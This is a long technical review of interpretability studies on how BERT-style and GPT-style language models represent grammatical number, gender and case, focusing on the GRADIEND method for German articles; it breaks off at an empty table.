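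One neuron in the tenth of BERT's twelve layers appeared for every combination with *these* or *those* and for none with *this* or *that*. Another, in the eleventh layer, appeared for most singular combinations and no plural ones. The main text gives 93 percent for *this* and 75 percent for *that*, while the appendix gives 88 and 81. The same two neurons appeared for sentences with irregular nouns such as *mice*, and for sentences with an adjective between determiner and noun, as in *these gray books*. The plural ending *-s* therefore can't be the whole explanation.

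Other neurons in the appendix don't divide as neatly into singular and plural. One in the last layer appeared for 85 percent of the combinations with *that* but none with *this*, so it seems to be tied to a word rather than to grammatical number. Another appeared for at least 90 percent of the combinations with each singular determiner, more often than the neuron Niu and colleagues chose as the singular one. They set it aside because it also scored very highly in 3 percent of the combinations with *these*.

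The two number neurons also seem to be specific to predicting determiners. When BERT had to predict the noun instead, as in *Craig explored that grocery store* versus *stores*, the search listed more than two dozen neurons each for the singular and the plural, but neither of those two. The search didn't find a single general component for number, though BERT may still have one.

English allows a partial test of whether a neuron represents number or a particular word, because *these* and *those* are different words with the same number. German articles pose the opposite problem, because the same word can mark different combinations of gender and case. A neuron that raises the probability of *der* would get the same score on a single sentence whether it represents one of the word's three combinations or the word itself.

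### Switching the neurons off

Niu and colleagues next set each number neuron's activation to zero and measured the relative change in a word's probability,

(p_after − p_before) / min(p_after, p_before),

so that a doubling counts as +1 and a halving as −1. With the plural neuron off, every plural modifier became significantly less likely, and most singular ones became more likely. For *these* and *those*, this is much what one would expect, because the search selects neurons that support those words. The new information comes from words that played no part in the search. *Two*, *both*, *several*, *multiple* and *various* also became less likely. Suppressing the singular neuron generally had the opposite effects, but they were weaker, and the adjectives *single*, *unique* and *sole* did not follow the pattern.

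These shifts seldom changed BERT's choice. It preferred the correct determiner in all 1,000 pairs before the intervention and in 94.8 percent of them afterwards. In three related sets of sentences, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. Evidently, the two neurons contribute to the decision, but BERT also has other ways to choose the correct determiner. In LLaMA-2, a much larger GPT-style model, suppressing the neurons for subject-verb agreement had an even weaker effect.

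Switching off the plural neuron also lowered the probability of *scattered*. Writers use this word more often with plural nouns, but *scattered rioting* is also grammatical. The intervention had smaller effects of the same kind on *any*, *all* and *unified*. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect how often words occur together and don't store grammatical knowledge.

*Scattered* is more common before plural nouns, so even a model with a perfectly general representation of "plural" would use that representation to predict the word, and would give it less probability if the representation were removed. Frequency effects like this are compatible with both hypotheses, which weakens the inference about *scattered*.

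A different experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of word-specific links, although it uses GPT-2 XL, which is not BERT-style. Niu and colleagues used ROME, an existing method for editing MLP weights, to make the model continue *The authors near the taxi drivers* with *is*. The edited model also wrote *is* after *The authors near the dancers*, but it still wrote *are* after *The pilots near the dancers*. In this example, the edit changed the verb form the model used with *authors* but not with other plural subjects.

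### Gender in reflexive pronouns

Niu and colleagues also searched for neurons behind gender agreement in anaphora, where a pronoun refers back to someone already mentioned. A typical item is *Katherine can't help herself*, with *himself* as the wrong alternative. For BERT they list three masculine neurons and two feminine ones, with one neuron on both lists. The other feminine neuron is also the only one they list for singular number in reflexive pronouns, which suggests it isn't specific to gender. They give no effect sizes for these neurons.

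Gender here means the gender of a person, such as someone named Katherine. A model can connect *Katherine* with *herself* through what it has learned about women's names, but there is no such clue to the gender of *Tisch*.

All of these BERT neurons are in the eighth layer or higher. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) found most of its gender neurons in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both GPT-style models. It looked for neurons that are more active on English sentences containing words such as *she* or *actress* than on masculine or neutral sentences. An attribution search instead looks for neurons that raise the probability of a word the model predicts. Reading a gendered word and producing one may involve different neurons, so both results could be right.

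### Deleting number from the activations

Studying single neurons may miss a feature that a model spreads over many dimensions. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) removed information about number from whole activation vectors in BERT and tested whether the model could still make verbs agree with their subjects. In *The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies*, BERT succeeds if it gives *goes* a higher probability than *go*. The test sentences came from Wikipedia.

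The deletion begins with a linear probe that predicts singular or plural from a vector r. The probe's weights form a direction θ in the same 768-dimensional space, and the program removes the part of r that lies along it:

r′ = r − (θ·r / ‖θ‖²) θ.

Some information about grammatical number may remain in r′, so the program trains a new probe, removes its direction too, and repeats this until linear probes can no longer predict grammatical number. Depending on the layer, this required removing 17 to 70 directions for nouns and 1 to 44 for hidden verbs. As a control, Lasri and colleagues removed equally many random directions.

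| Layer where the deletion took place | Accuracy lost, number deleted at the noun | Accuracy lost, number deleted at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 32 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing random directions lowers the score by at most one point everywhere except at the input, where it drops by six points at the noun and three at the verb. BERT therefore uses the grammatical number that linear probes find, but only at the noun up to about layer 8 and only at the gap from layer 9.

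The lower rows of the table show that a probe can detect information the model no longer needs at that position for this task. In layers 9 to 12, a probe can recover the noun's number almost perfectly from the noun's vector, yet deleting that information there does not hurt performance because it has already reached the gap.

Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention to trace how number information gets from the noun to the verb. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they stopped the verb's position from attending directly to the noun over a range of layers, but by up to 40 when they stopped every position from doing so. Much of the information apparently travels through other words in the sentence. Blocking attention in a single layer had practically no effect, so no one layer is responsible for the transfer.

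Directions learned from nouns had little effect when the researchers deleted them at the verb, and vice versa. BERT thus represents the same grammatical feature differently in different types of word. If gender works the same way, the direction a probe finds on a visible *Hund* may be irrelevant at a hidden article.

### Changing a noun's gender in the sentence

Deleting directions from activations may remove other information along with the target feature. To avoid this, *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) changes the input sentence instead. For example, its program turns the Spanish sentence *El programador talentoso escribió el código* ("The talented programmer wrote the code") into *La programadora talentosa escribió el código*. The program replaces the noun with its feminine form and adjusts the article and adjective, which it finds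 by analyzing the sentence's grammatical structure. A native speaker checked 100 of the altered sentences and accepted 73.

For gender, the method works only with nouns for people and other animate beings. *Puente* (bridge) is masculine and has no feminine counterpart, so its gender can't be changed without changing the noun. *Programador* and *programadora* therefore also differ in meaning, not just in grammatical gender. XLM-RoBERTa, for instance, gave *hermoso* or *hermosa* ("beautiful") a higher probability with feminine nouns and *racional* ("rational") a higher probability with masculine nouns.

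With N matched pairs of sentences, the average effect of gender on a word's vector is

ψ = (1/N) Σᵢ [rᵢ(masculine) − rᵢ(feminine)].

Both vectors in a pair come from the same context, so differences in topic cancel out. Xiao and Li's centroid method subtracts one group average from the other, which leaves those differences in.

Amini and colleagues then tested whether ψ could reproduce the effect of actually changing the sentence. They hid a noun, its article or its adjective, then added ψ to the vector XLM-RoBERTa uses to predict the hidden word, or subtracted ψ from it. The table shows how far the resulting predictions were from those for the changed sentence, where 0 would be a perfect match.

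| Changed feature and hidden word | Original vector | Adjusted by difference of group averages | Adjusted by ψ from matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, article | 4.85 | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| Gender, adjective | 2.29 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Gender, noun | 3.75 | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| Number, article | 6.93 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| Number, adjective | 5.63 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Number, noun | 5.50 | 2.25 | 2.41 |

The first row comes closest to the German article task because it involves a BERT-style model, a hidden article and a change of gender. Adding one fixed vector moved the model's predictions most of the way to those for the other gender, although results varied considerably between sentences. The matched pairs gave a better vector than the group averages did for gender, but a slightly worse one for number.

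The vector may nevertheless represent articles more than gender. The program adds it just before the model computes word probabilities, where favouring *la* could look the same as favouring the feminine. In multilingual BERT, the average gender effects on nouns and on articles also had only moderately similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.58 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0), compared with 0.86 for nouns and adjectives. Like the results of Lasri and colleagues, this is a reason not to assume that one direction represents gender for every type of word.

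The altered sentences also exposed a weakness in probes. A probe could predict the noun's gender with over 90 percent accuracy from a vector representing the whole sentence. Its accuracy dropped to about 60 percent, not far above chance, when the test set included altered sentences. The probe had apparently learned which topics go with masculine and feminine nouns.

### Shared units for different kinds of agreement

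If a model had a reusable component for agreement, several kinds of agreement should depend on it. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for shared units in seven GPT-style models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. A unit here is one activation dimension in one layer. For each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, they compared each unit's activation at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then kept the 1 percent of units with the largest statistical difference.

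The selection was stable. Units selected separately from two halves of the sentences for one phenomenon overlapped by 63 to 95 percent. The overlap was about 1 percent in a control that used only grammatical sentences and arbitrary labels. Setting the selected units to zero reduced accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units.

These averages combine very different results. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma but by only 0.8 in DeepSeek. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues switched off 5 percent of the units, accuracy fell by 15.2 points if the units were the selected ones and by 12.7 if they were random, so most of the drop had little to do with grammar.

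Different kinds of agreement shared some units. The lists of units for determiner-noun, subject-verb and pronoun agreement overlapped by 15 to 23 percent on average, while the lists for agreement and other phenomena overlapped by 6 to 8 percent. Part of the overlap between kinds of agreement may reflect a general reaction to odd sentences, however. When the researchers swapped a noun or verb for one that didn't fit the meaning but broke no grammatical rule, the units they found overlapped with the agreement units by 13 percent, less than two points below the bottom of the range for agreement.

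They repeated the analysis in Russian, using only Gemma. Russian adjectives agree with nouns in gender, number and case. Agreement within the noun phrase was again one of the categories whose phenomena shared the most units with each other, relative to their overlap with phenomena in other categories. About 10 percent of the agreement units were common to Russian and English.

This suggests that some units are shared, but it doesn't show that they select the correct form. The method finds units whose activation differs after the model has processed an error, and switching off a whole list doesn't separately test the units it shares with another list. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that the shared units need to be tested directly.

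### Features from sparse autoencoders

Individual dimensions may also be a poor unit of analysis because one dimension can take part in many features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,

where most of the strengths fᵢ are zero. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature and try to work out what it stands for.

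In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann and colleagues applied this to Llama 3 and Aya-23, neither of which is BERT-style. For grammatical concepts including masculine gender and accusative case, they counted the languages in which each feature was influential. The counts roughly followed a power law, with many features influential in few languages and a small number influential in many. For most concepts, several features were shared by nearly all the languages that mark the concept. Such a feature cannot depend on a single word form such as *der*, but it could still combine case with something that often accompanies it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also lists LinguaLens, a 2025 project that uses sparse autoencoders to study linguistic mechanisms in large models.

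The dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn are not fully reliable. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) cite research in which sparse autoencoders found interpretable features even in untrained networks, and in which two training runs produced different features. They preferred to search directly for a direction that changes the model's answer.

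### Swapping a single direction

Their method, distributed alignment search, uses pairs of sentences such as *Der Mann neben dem Schrank* and *Die Männer neben dem Schrank* ("The man / the men next to the cupboard"). A model should continue the singular sentence with *ist* ("is") and the plural one with *sind* ("are"). Let b be an activation vector from the singular sentence and s the vector from the same place in the plural one. The program replaces b with

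b′ = b + (s·a − b·a) a,

where a is a direction of length 1. This gives b the plural sentence's value along a and leaves everything else in the vector alone. Training adjusts a until the swap makes the model favour *sind*. A direction found this way has changed the model's answer by design, so the important tests use sentences, languages and words that played no part in the training.

Boguraev and colleagues trained such directions in four GPT-style models with 1 to 3.4 billion weights. They covered fifteen languages, including German, but not every language in every task. Besides number agreement, they studied a type of embedded question and the choice between "he" and "she" after a name, as in *Thomas aß, weil er* ... ("Thomas ate because he ..."). This second kind of gender agreement again depends on whether the name is a man's or a woman's, not on the grammatical gender of a noun like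 *Tisch*.

A direction trained in one language also worked in others, and the effect was statistically significant in every task and model. It worked better between languages with similar grammar. In number agreement, the position where the swap was effective shifted from the subject in early layers to the last word in late layers. Lasri and colleagues had found a similar shift from noun to verb in BERT.

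A swap might disrupt the model and shift many probabilities, so Boguraev and colleagues added a random-label control. They kept the sentences about the man and the men but measured two words unrelated to number. In German these were *Hund* ("dog") and *geben* ("give") in place of *ist* and *sind*. If the swap moved probability from *Hund* to *geben* as strongly as from *ist* to *sind*, it would not be specific to agreement. The effects were much larger on the real answers than on the random ones. Swaps also had little effect on the other two constructions.

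The researchers also tested whether the direction was tied to the verbs used in training. Without retraining it, they measured *hat* and *haben* ("has" and "have") instead of *ist* and *sind*. The swap still worked within and across languages, and clearly better than with random labels. This is good evidence that these models have a reusable component for number, since one direction controls several verbs in several languages.

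The researchers could not run this test on gender because they had no suitable alternative to the words for "he" and "she". Their gender direction might therefore represent the pronouns themselves, and the random-label control cannot rule this out. The control would have the same limitation with German articles. A direction that raised the probability of *der* in all three of its cells would pass, because there is no reason to expect it to affect *Hund* or *geben*.

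## Turning an article swap into a weight gradient

A researcher has to separate the grammatical functions of *der* from the start to distinguish a change to one of them from a change to the word itself. Drechsel and colleagues therefore sort their sentences by cell and compute, for each cell, which weight changes would make a model prefer a different article.

They use gradients rather than activations. While the article is hidden, a model computes the same activations for *___ Hund beißt den Mann* ("___ dog bites the man") whether the target word is *der* or *die*, so comparing them shows no difference. The gradients do differ, because the target word is used to compute the error score. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) describes this as a general advantage of gradients. Methods that compare activations have to put the candidate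 word into the sentence first.

### Two gradients for one gap

The sentence about the dog belongs to the masculine nominative. Its correct article, *der*, is the factual target. The alternative target is *die*, the article the sentence would need if its subject were feminine. Drechsel and colleagues compute one weight gradient for each target, ∇F and ∇A, and subtract:

∇Δ = ∇F − ∇A.

The effect of the subtraction is easiest to see at the model's last step, where every word in the vocabulary has a score. As a word's score rises, the error changes at a rate equal to the word's probability, minus 1 if it is the target. Suppose the model gives *der* a probability of 0.990, *die* 0.004 and *das* 0.001.

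| Word | Slope with target *der* | Slope with target *die* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| der | −0.010 | 0.990 | −1 |
| die | 0.004 | −0.996 | +1 |
| das | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

The difference is always −1 for the factual target, +1 for the alternative and 0 for every other word, however confident the model is. Tracing these slopes back through the layers gives a slope for each weight. Together, the weight slopes form ∇Δ, the gradient of log(*p*(die)/*p*(der)). Adding a small multiple of ∇Δ to the weights makes *die* more likely relative to *der*.

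Drechsel and Herbold (2025) introduced this subtraction in *GRADIEND* to study social bias. In one of their examples, *Alice explained the vision as best ___ could*, *she* is the factual target and *he* is the alternative. They reasoned that the parts of the gradient shared by both targets cancel out, leaving only the parts related to the feature.

For German articles, ∇Δ is still ambiguous. *Die* and *der* differ in gender here, but they are also different words, and ∇Δ reflects both differences. In the original study, Drechsel and Herbold left out the weights of the prediction head, the final part that scores words, so that the changes would affect the language model itself, but they kept all the other weights, including the word vectors. BERT-style models commonly use the same table of word vectors to read words and to score them, so leaving out the head doesn't necessarily keep the entries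 for individual words out of the gradient.

Each gradient usually covers a batch of 32 sentences from the same cell (four for the largest model), so the peculiarities of individual nouns and contexts partly average out.

### Nineteen swaps between seven pairs of words

Drechsel and colleagues train only on swaps that change either gender or case, not both. Thirty pairs of cells meet this condition, but in five of them the article stays the same, as in the dative, where masculine and neuter both take *dem*. They use 19 of the remaining 25.

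| Pair of articles | Swaps that change gender | Swaps that change case |
|---|---|---|
| der / die | masculine–feminine in the nominative | feminine: nominative–dative, nominative–genitive, accusative–dative, accusative–genitive |
| der / dem | feminine–masculine and feminine–neuter in the dative | masculine: nominative–dative |
| der / des | feminine–masculine and feminine–neuter in the genitive | masculine: nominative–genitive |
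| das / die | feminine–neuter in the nominative and in the accusative | – |
| das / dem | – | neuter: nominative–dative, accusative–dative |
| das / des | – | neuter: nominative–genitive, accusative–genitive |
| dem / des | – | masculine: dative–genitive; neuter: dative–genitive |

The same two words appear in several swaps because of syncretism. *Der* fills three cells and *die* fills two, which makes six combinations. One of them, masculine nominative with feminine accusative, is excluded because it changes both gender and case.

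The five *der*/*die* swaps are the most useful for distinguishing rule encoding from memorisation. In the nominative, replacing *der* with *die* changes the gender from masculine to feminine. In *Die Kinder gaben ___ Lehrerin die Zeichnung* ("The children gave the teacher the drawing"), the same replacement keeps the gender feminine and changes the case from dative to nominative or accusative. These two swaps should require rather different weight changes under the rule-encoding hypothesis, but similar ones under the memorisation hypothesis.

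Each of the six omitted swaps involves a pair of words that no other swap shares, so Drechsel and colleagues would have had nothing to compare it with. Five of the six involve *den*, which no trained swap includes, so masculine accusative sentences appear only as examples in which nothing should change.

Each swap runs in both directions. In feminine nominative sentences, *die* is the factual target and *der* is the alternative, so their ∇Δ favours *der* over *die*.

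### Identity pairs for the other ten cells

The gradients train GRADIEND, a simple network that compresses a gradient into one number and decodes that number into an estimate of ∇Δ. For each network, two cells supply the swaps and the other ten supply identity pairs, in which the correct article is both the factual and the alternative target. In *Das Buch ___ Lehrerin ist neu* ("The teacher's book is new"), both targets are *der*. The two gradients are then equal, so ∇Δ is zero and the network should learn to output no change. The program takes batches from the twelve cells in rotation and repeats sentences from the smaller sets, so ten of every twelve batches consist of identity pairs.

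Drechsel and colleagues call this an explicit do-not-change constraint, meant to keep the update specific to the trained swap. It is weaker than the name suggests. It constrains only what the network produces from the gradient for *der* in the sentence about the teacher's book. Training never applies the finished update to the language model, so the constraint doesn't cover how the update changes the model's predictions for that sentence. Training also never teaches the network to ignore the gradient for *die* in this sentence. A network could therefore handle every identity pair perfectly and still produce an update that makes *die* more likely in all three cells of *der*.

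### Why the input is the gradient for the wrong article

In the original method, the network predicted ∇Δ from ∇F, the gradient for the correct word. Drechsel and colleagues found this unstable for German articles, because the models often give the correct article a probability so close to 1 that ∇F is close to zero. In the example above, no slope for the target *der* is larger than 0.01. If the model gave *der* a probability of 0.9999, none would be larger than 0.0001. The slopes for the target *die* stay close to 1 in both cases, so the study uses ∇A as the input instead.

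This solves the practical problem, but the arithmetic has two side effects. When the model is confident in the correct article, ∇F is almost zero and ∇Δ is almost equal to −∇A, so on a swap the network has to do little more than reverse the sign of its input. On identity pairs, ∇A is the gradient for the correct article, which is also close to zero when the model is confident. The network may therefore output zero on these pairs because its input is small, without using any information about gender or case. Its success on them is weak evidence that it has isolated one cell.

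Later work has kept the alternative gradient. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *The GRADIEND Python Package*, used the nominative *der*/*die* swap to test a way to save memory. Before training the network, they discarded the weights with the smallest average gradients and checked how many of the 1,000 most affected weights survived. Ranking the weights by ∇F, ∇A or ∇Δ usually gave similar results. They made ∇A the provisional default because it performed about as well as ∇Δ and requires one gradient per example instead of two. The test covered one swap and one random seed, and it compared ways to choose which weights to keep, so it is weak evidence about how the choice of input affects what the network learns.

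### Wikipedia sentences and their labels

The sentences come from a March 2022 copy of German Wikipedia. Drechsel and colleagues took short runs of consecutive articles and skipped long stretches in between, to cover many topics without processing the whole encyclopedia. spaCy, a language-processing program, then labelled the gender, case and number of each determiner.

A sentence enters a cell's set only if spaCy assigns every occurrence of the article in it to that cell. The sentence must also be 50 to 500 characters long, with at most three names and at most four occurrences of the article, all of which the program hides. The paper's example, *Der Algorithmus analysiert die Struktur der Daten* ("The algorithm analyses the structure of the data"), supplies a masculine nominative example and a feminine accusative one. Read literally, the first condition would exclude this sentence from the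 masculine nominative set, because its second *der* is plural.

Drechsel and colleagues checked spaCy's labels by labelling 20 random sentences from each cell by hand. The table gives the size of each set and, in brackets, the share of the 20 that spaCy labelled correctly.

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 34,350 (80%) | 30,538 (100%) | 23,437 (80%) | 34,087 (70%) |
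| Neuter | 33,350 (90%) | 19,012 (85%) | 16,075 (95%) | 25,351 (70%) |
| Feminine | 61,328 (80%) | 34,801 (70%) | 46,601 (85%) | 38,811 (90%) |

The body of the paper gives the size of the smallest set as 19,000 sentences, but the neuter dative set has only 16,075. About 80 percent of each set is for training, with the rest split equally between validation and testing.

Overall, spaCy was right on about 83 percent of the sentences. Its accuracy was lowest for the genitive, at 77 percent, although it did well on the feminine genitive and as poorly on the feminine accusative as on the two genitives with *des*. These figures are rough because each cell has only 20 sentences. A result of 70 percent is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50 to 85 percent. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) report in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* accompanying their conference paper that one of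 the three did all the labelling, without written guidelines.

Some errors are words that aren't singular articles, such as *der* used as a relative pronoun ("who" or "which"). Drechsel and colleagues expect these to add only random noise. They are more concerned about articles assigned to the wrong cell, which were most common for *des*. Of the 23 occurrences that spaCy labelled masculine genitive, seven were neuter, and of the 20 it labelled neuter, three were masculine.

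They reply that such mix-ups are common only for *des*, and that the results look the same for sets with few of them, especially those for *der* and for *die* in the nominative. They also point out that GRADIEND coped with noisy data on race and religion in the original study. The first argument is stronger. Only four of the 73 occurrences of *der* in the manual check were in the wrong cell of *der*, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the results for the *der*/*die* swaps. The argument is weaker elsewhere, since four of the 25 occurrences of *die* that spaCy labelled accusative were nominative.

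These mix-ups also bias the results toward the memorisation hypothesis, which predicts greater similarity between cells that share a word. The program selects sentences by the visible article first, so an article in the wrong cell always belongs to another cell with the same word. A masculine genitive set that is partly neuter, for example, will resemble the neuter genitive set more than it should. Comparisons between the two genitives with *des* therefore deserve the most caution.

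The study also needs sentences in which a change to the articles should make no difference. Drechsel and colleagues collected 9,570 of them from a 2024 corpus of German news, excluding sentences that contain determiners or third-person pronouns, are very short, or consist mostly of names. This neutral set can reveal general damage to a model. It is less suited to detecting damage to how the model handles the words most closely related to the articles, such as *ein* ("a") or *er* ("he"), because the filter removes sentences that contain them.

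### Six models, two with an added classifier

| Model | Weights | Languages | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 109.1 million | German | BERT-style |
| GermanGPT-2 | 124.4 million | German | GPT-style |
| EuroBERT | 211.8 million | several | BERT-style |
| GBERT | 335.7 million | German | BERT-style |
| ModernGBERT | 1.06 billion | German | BERT-style |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 3.21 billion | several | GPT-style |

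GPT-style models posed no problem in the original study, because the name *Alice* comes before the pronoun. In German, the noun that determines the article comes after the gap, so Drechsel and colleagues added a marker for the gap to the vocabulary of GermanGPT-2 and LLaMA. They let the model read past the gap, averaged its final vectors at the next few positions and trained a small classifier to choose one of the six articles from that average.

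Averaging over too few positions may leave out the noun when an adjective precedes it, while averaging over too many makes the noun contribute little. The average therefore covers three positions for GermanGPT-2 and five for LLaMA. The models' own weights stayed frozen while the classifier learned, because otherwise the later gradients might have shown where this training had changed the model.

The classifier is not very accurate. Its F1 score, averaged over the six articles, was roughly between 0.3 and 0.45 for the numbers of positions Drechsel and colleagues tried. Random guessing among equally common articles would give about 0.17. They concede that the result is "not too great" but consider it sufficient for training GRADIEND.

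Such a classifier will rarely be almost certain of the correct article, so its factual gradients should not shrink towards zero as they do in a confident BERT-style model. Identity pairs therefore give the network larger inputs, and a difference between BERT-style and GPT-style models may come from the classifier rather than from how the models store grammar. The task also differs from what GPT-style models learned to do in training. Because the classifier can output only articles, Drechsel and colleagues use the models' ordinary next-word predictions for the neutral sentences.

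They acknowledge that the classifier limits direct comparison, but take the general agreement between the two types of model as a sign that its influence is small. That agreement is some reassurance about the broad pattern, but it cannot support finer comparisons. For example, it cannot show whether LLaMA relies less on memorised words because it is larger, since LLaMA also differs from the BERT-style models in training and in how it produces the article.

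## Learning one update direction from many gradients

Averaging over a batch of sentences removes only some of what is specific to each sentence, so two batches from the same cell give somewhat different gradient differences, ∇Δ. GRADIEND, short for "gradient encoder decoder", extracts what many such differences have in common. It reconstructs each ∇Δ from a single number, so all its outputs lie on one line. The update to the language model's weights comes from this line.

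### From a gradient to one number and back

Drechsel and colleagues train a separate GRADIEND network for each of their 19 swaps. Its input g is the gradient for the alternative article, a list with one entry for each of the language model's n weights. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes

h = tanh(W_e·g + b_e).

The encoder multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of W_e, a list of n learned numbers, then sums the products and adds a learned number, b_e. The function tanh then maps the result to a value between −1 and 1. For example, 0 stays 0, 1 becomes about 0.76 and 3 becomes about 0.995.

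The second half, the decoder, turns h back into a list of n numbers,

dec(h) = h·W_d + b_d,

where W_d and b_d are also learned lists of length n. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to reduce the squared reconstruction error,

‖dec(h) − ∇Δ‖²,

which adds up the squared gaps between the output and ∇Δ over all the weights.

The three lists and b_e contain 3n + 1 learned numbers, which for GermanBERT is up to 327 million, three times as many as in the language model. Training lasts 5,000 steps with one gradient each, so every cell contributes about 400 gradients. A network this large could fit almost any labels on so few examples, so only its results on new sentences are informative. Drechsel and colleagues train each network with three random seeds and keep the run that does best on validation sentences.

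To edit the language model, they set h* to 1 or −1 by hand, choose a step size α and compute new weights

W′ = W + α·dec(h*).

One sign favours *die* over *der*, and the other does the opposite. This step does not use the encoder, and the new weights apply to every sentence the model reads afterwards.

### Origins in research on social bias

Drechsel and Herbold presented GRADIEND at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They tested it on seven models, four of them BERT-style. They studied gender through *he* and *she*. For race and religion, they hid words such as *Jewish* in Wikipedia sentences and used the corresponding word for another group as the alternative.

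To test the encoder, Drechsel and Herbold labeled one category 1 and the other −1, then correlated the labels with h on new examples. Averaged over all models and pairs of categories, the correlation was 95.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. It fell to 86.2 when they added neutral words labeled 0. The encoder mostly gave these words values near zero, although its training had included no neutral examples.

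These averages come partly from the best of several runs. Drechsel and Herbold kept the best of three runs for gender, and the article study does the same. In some runs on gender, training failed and the encoder gave both categories the same value. In a check of three runs for the smaller BERT model, the correlation with neutral words included was 71 in two runs and 8 in the third.

A feature can also be narrow despite a high correlation. Drechsel and Herbold trained the gender encoders only on *he* and *she*, then applied them to gradients for *woman* and *man*, *mother* and *father*, and similar pairs. Three of the four BERT-style models still separated female from male words, though less clearly. The fourth, RoBERTa, had a perfect correlation of 100.0 on *he* and *she* but seemed to have learned a feature specific to those two words.

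### An example with three weights

Suppose a language model had only three weights. The table gives invented numbers for one example from each cell of the nominative *der*/*die* swap and for one identity pair, where the desired change is zero.

| Sentence | Input gradient g | Target ∇Δ | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative, with *die* in place of *der* | (1.9, 0.2, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | 0.96 |
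| Feminine nominative, with *der* in place of *die* | (−1.9, 0.2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | −0.96 |
| Feminine genitive, with *der* as both targets | (0, 0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

In the masculine sentence, the error for *die* rises at a rate of 1.9 as the first weight increases. Since ∇Δ is the gradient for the correct article minus the gradient for the alternative, the gradient for *der* must be (−0.1, 0.2, 0). The second weight affects the error for both articles equally, so it cancels out of ∇Δ. Only the first weight affects the choice between them.

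With W_e = (1, 0, 0) and b_e = 0, the encoder uses only the first entry of g. It gives h = tanh(1.9) ≈ 0.96 for the masculine sentence, −0.96 for the feminine nominative and 0 for the identity pair. A decoder with W_d ≈ (−2.09, 0, 0) and b_d = 0 turns 0.96 into −2 and reproduces all three targets with zero reconstruction error.

With h* = 1 and α = 0.01, the update lowers the first weight by about 0.021. In the masculine sentence, the error for *die* changes by roughly 1.9 × (−0.021) = −0.04. Because the error is −log *p*, the probability of *die* rises by about 4 percent, for example from 0.040 to 0.0416. The error for *der* rises by about 0.002, so its probability falls by about 0.2 percent.

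For any sentence in which *der* is correct, a small update changes log(*p*(die)/*p*(der)) by approximately

α · dec(h*) · D,

where D is the sentence's own gradient difference for replacing *der* with *die*. The product of the two lists is positive when the decoded vector and D point in broadly the same direction. In that case, the update favours *die*. This holds in every cell, including those for which nobody wanted a change.

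### What identity pairs constrain

The formulas show how far identity pairs can keep the update specific to the trained swap, though this is an inference from them, not a result that the study reports.

On an identity pair, the target is zero, so the reconstruction error is ‖h·W_d + b_d‖². The simplest way to reduce it is to bring both h and b_d close to zero. Suppose the encoder has reached its intended values: 1 for the masculine nominative, −1 for the feminine nominative and 0 for the other ten cells. Let T₁ and T₂ be the average gradient differences in the two trained cells. Finding the best decoder is then an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

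W_d = (T₁ − T₂)/2 and b_d = (T₁ + T₂)/12.

Without identity pairs, the main update direction W_d would be the same, but b_d would be (T₁ + T₂)/2, which is six times as large. If the encoder gives the identity pairs nonzero values, they can change the length of W_d and the proportions of T₁ and T₂ in it, but they cannot add a new direction because their targets are all zeros. This solution minimises the loss, though five thousand training steps may not reach it exactly.

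T₁ favours *die* over *der* in masculine nominative sentences. T₂ favours *der* over *die* in feminine nominative sentences, so −T₂ favours *die* there. W_d is therefore the average change that makes *die* more likely relative to *der* in both cells, whichever article the grammar requires. The sum T₁ + T₂ favours the incorrect article in both cells, which weakens the link between the sentence and its article. Identity pairs suppress this component.

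In the original study, which had no identity pairs, Drechsel and Herbold took sentences such as *My friend, ___, loves taking care of babies* and added up the probabilities that the smaller BERT model gave to female and to male names. Before any update, female names received 41.3 percent and male names 53.8 percent. An update with h = 0 and α = 0.01, which consists of b_d alone, brought these to 42.4 and 49.4 percent. With h = 1 and α = −0.01, female names received 94.8 percent and male names 3.4 percent. As the least-squares solution suggests, b_d made the model more balanced here, while W_d pushed it towards one gender.

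The update in that experiment also changed which names the model predicted, although no name was a training target. Such effects on untargeted words may be welcome for social gender, since a general feature should affect names as well as pronouns, but for German articles they make it harder to leave the other cells unchanged.

Training never computes the gradient for *die* in the feminine genitive sentence *Das Buch ___ Lehrerin ist neu* ("The teacher's book is new"). Two possibilities fit the three-weight example equally well.

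| Gradient for *die* in the feminine genitive | Gradient difference D | Change in log(*p*(die)/*p*(der)) after the update | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
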